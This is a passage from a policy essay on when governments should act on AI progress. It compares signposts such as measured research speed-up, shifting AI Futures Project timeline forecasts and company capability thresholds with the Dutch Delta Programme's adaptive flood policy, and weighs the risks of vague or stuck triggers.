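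Measured research speed-up could give the earliest warning, because AI that helps researchers today leads to better products later, but it is also the hardest for outsiders to check. For example, 凤凰网 points out that the public version of METR's assessment omits the specific evidence for ruling out training compute as the cause. A government could rely on METR's judgement, but a company that opposed the inspectorate could fairly ask to see the evidence behind it. One solution is to give a public body confidential access and let it publish only whether the signpost has reached its trigger. Secrecy matters less for prices, because officials can buy and test any agent that ordinary organisations can afford.

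Water managers face a similar choice. The river's peak flow matters most for floods, but Haasnoot and colleagues note that it varies too much from year to year to reveal climate change quickly. They consider sea level, population and land use easier to monitor because these change gradually. AI offers few signposts that are both gradual and informative, so a government would probably need to track several and have a rule for what to do when they conflict.

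### How fast the forecasts move

Officials might prefer to watch expert forecasts, which combine all this evidence. The AI Futures Project has published a series of them since 2025, and the dates have moved in both directions:

| Published | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Artificial general intelligence | 2027 the most likely year; medians somewhat later |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 (Kokotajlo); early 2032 (Lifland) |
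| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo); mid-2030 (Lifland) |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Even chance before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 (all the forecasters) |

The first row comes from *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). The new equations from December 2025 moved the forecast date for automated coding several years later.

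The forecasts then reversed direction. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that METR had revised its time-horizon data and that new models had continued the fast trend. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He was also impressed by one model, Claude Opus 4.6, and, as a matter of judgement rather than measurement, cut the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one.

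In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly earlier dates. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) made a much larger change. Responding within days to METR's assessment of Anthropic, the forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. They define this milestone as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo's date moved at least a year earlier in twelve weeks. The forecasters published quickly because they considered the news urgent, and they warn that the modelling may contain errors, though they doubt these would change the main conclusion.

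A comparison with the original story changed just as abruptly. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was at about 65% of the story's pace, and by July they had raised that figure. In November the group calculated that, if METR was right, AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the story. Both can be true because they measure different quantities, but a government that tracked only one would have missed the other.

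Forecasts that change this much make poor triggers. Suppose a law had required the government to start building once Lifland's median for the Automated Coder was less than five years away. The median was about six years away in December 2025 and little more than four in April 2026, so it went from about a year above the threshold to almost a year below it between two updates. Kokotajlo's median would have met the condition on both dates.

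More data may not reduce the uncertainty either. When a reader asked whether a year of new evidence would help, the AI Futures Project replied that it should reduce the uncertainty on average but could easily increase it. If progress is slower than expected, the possible dates spread over more years. Forecasts are still a good reason to check the signposts early, since forecasters may notice a change before the official measurements show it.

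### How fast governments move

The Dutch government launched the Delta Programme in 2011 to manage future flood risks. The programme reviews its policies every six years, according to *Explaining the adaptation gap in Dutch coastal risk management through lock-in mechanisms* (De Botselier, Groen and colleagues, 2025). That pace suits sea levels because they rise slowly, but in six years an AI time horizon that doubled every 12 months would grow 64-fold, and one that doubled every 4 months would grow about 260,000-fold. An AI inspectorate would need to hold reviews at least every few months, and its officials would need the authority to act on them without a new law.

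AI rules can change faster than sea defences, but not always because of evidence. President Trump revoked the 2023 US executive order on AI after fifteen months. The EU's AI Act is hard to amend as a whole, though regulators can update some of its provisions. Kolt and colleagues found that the main AI frameworks all allow for change but do not specify what information should prompt it. For instance, it is unclear what the EU would have to learn before adding a system to its high-risk list.

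Kolt and colleagues don't think vague triggers are necessarily a fault, because detailed rules can't anticipate everything. For a project that takes four years to build, though, a vague trigger adds delay, because the argument about what counts as evidence would start only when the evidence arrived. Haasnoot and colleagues found the same problem in water policy, where politicians sometimes keep targets vague, so nobody can say when a policy has failed.

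AI companies have gone further than governments in writing triggers down. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have capability thresholds that require stronger safeguards. But these thresholds are internal, and a company can also write triggers that loosen its rules. Mengesha notes that Anthropic allows itself to lower its safeguards if a competitor passes a threshold without such safeguards.

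### Can an adjustable plan get stuck?

El-Taliawi and Goyal (2026), in *The Politics of Policy Robustness*, argue that the features meant to keep a policy flexible can make it rigid, or open it to opportunists. People who benefit from the first version form a coalition to protect it. Money and staff go to the path already chosen, which makes the alternatives harder to adopt. Busy officials may play down a trigger to avoid a disruptive change. Each review also gives people with other aims a chance to reopen the whole policy.

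All four could happen to the inspectorate. Inspectors hired in the first year would have good reason to oppose a pause in the second. Companies that sell agents could argue at every review that the latest measurement was too uncertain to act on.

El-Taliawi and Goyal base the argument on established theories of how policies change, but found little research that tests it. Of 312 publications on robust and adaptive policy, only 15 used terms from four leading theories in their titles or abstracts, and some of those used the terms in a different sense. Only two studied how an adaptive policy develops over time. These counts show that researchers have neglected the problem, but they don't measure how often it occurs.

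The Dutch programme provides some direct evidence. Its policies are based on a sea-level rise of at most one metre by 2100, although Dutch meteorologists think more than two metres is possible if Antarctica melts faster. The 2021 review made no significant change, and De Botselier and colleagues interviewed 13 experts to find out why. Long experience had made sand replenishment and dikes cheap and familiar, the public trusted them, and some elected officials feared that talk of extreme scenarios would look like scaremongering. The programme's own fund spends almost all its money on defences that meet standards based on projections from 2009 to 2014.

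Apart from the fund, most of these pressures predate the adaptive programme. The case therefore shows that regular reviews did not overcome existing habits, but is weaker evidence that adjustability created new ones. De Botselier and colleagues also looked for powerful groups that kept the policy in place for their own benefit and found none. Dredging companies, the most likely candidates, were helping to develop the alternatives. AI companies might behave differently, because delaying an inspectorate could directly save them money.

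Fixed policies get stuck too, and governments change them anyway when they fail. According to Haasnoot and colleagues, an advantage of adaptive plans is that they make such changes part of a recognised process instead of a series of improvisations. El-Taliawi and Goyal don't reject adaptive policy, but they want its designers to separate the parts that should last from the parts that should change, and to work out who will resist each adjustment. Parliament could, for example, make the inspectorate's powers and funding permanent and let only its opening date depend on the signposts.

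Mengesha proposes a way to make triggers harder to ignore. AI companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans with a public registry, stating what would make them act, what they would do and how much they would spend. They could post a bond and lose it if they failed to act. An independent panel with rotating members would choose the scenarios. Nobody has tried this for AI, and Mengesha expects companies to resist because written triggers limit their freedom. False alarms are also a danger. If the government opened the inspectorate on a mistaken signal and the inspectors sat idle for two years, officials would come under pressure to raise the trigger value, which could cause them to miss a real signal later.
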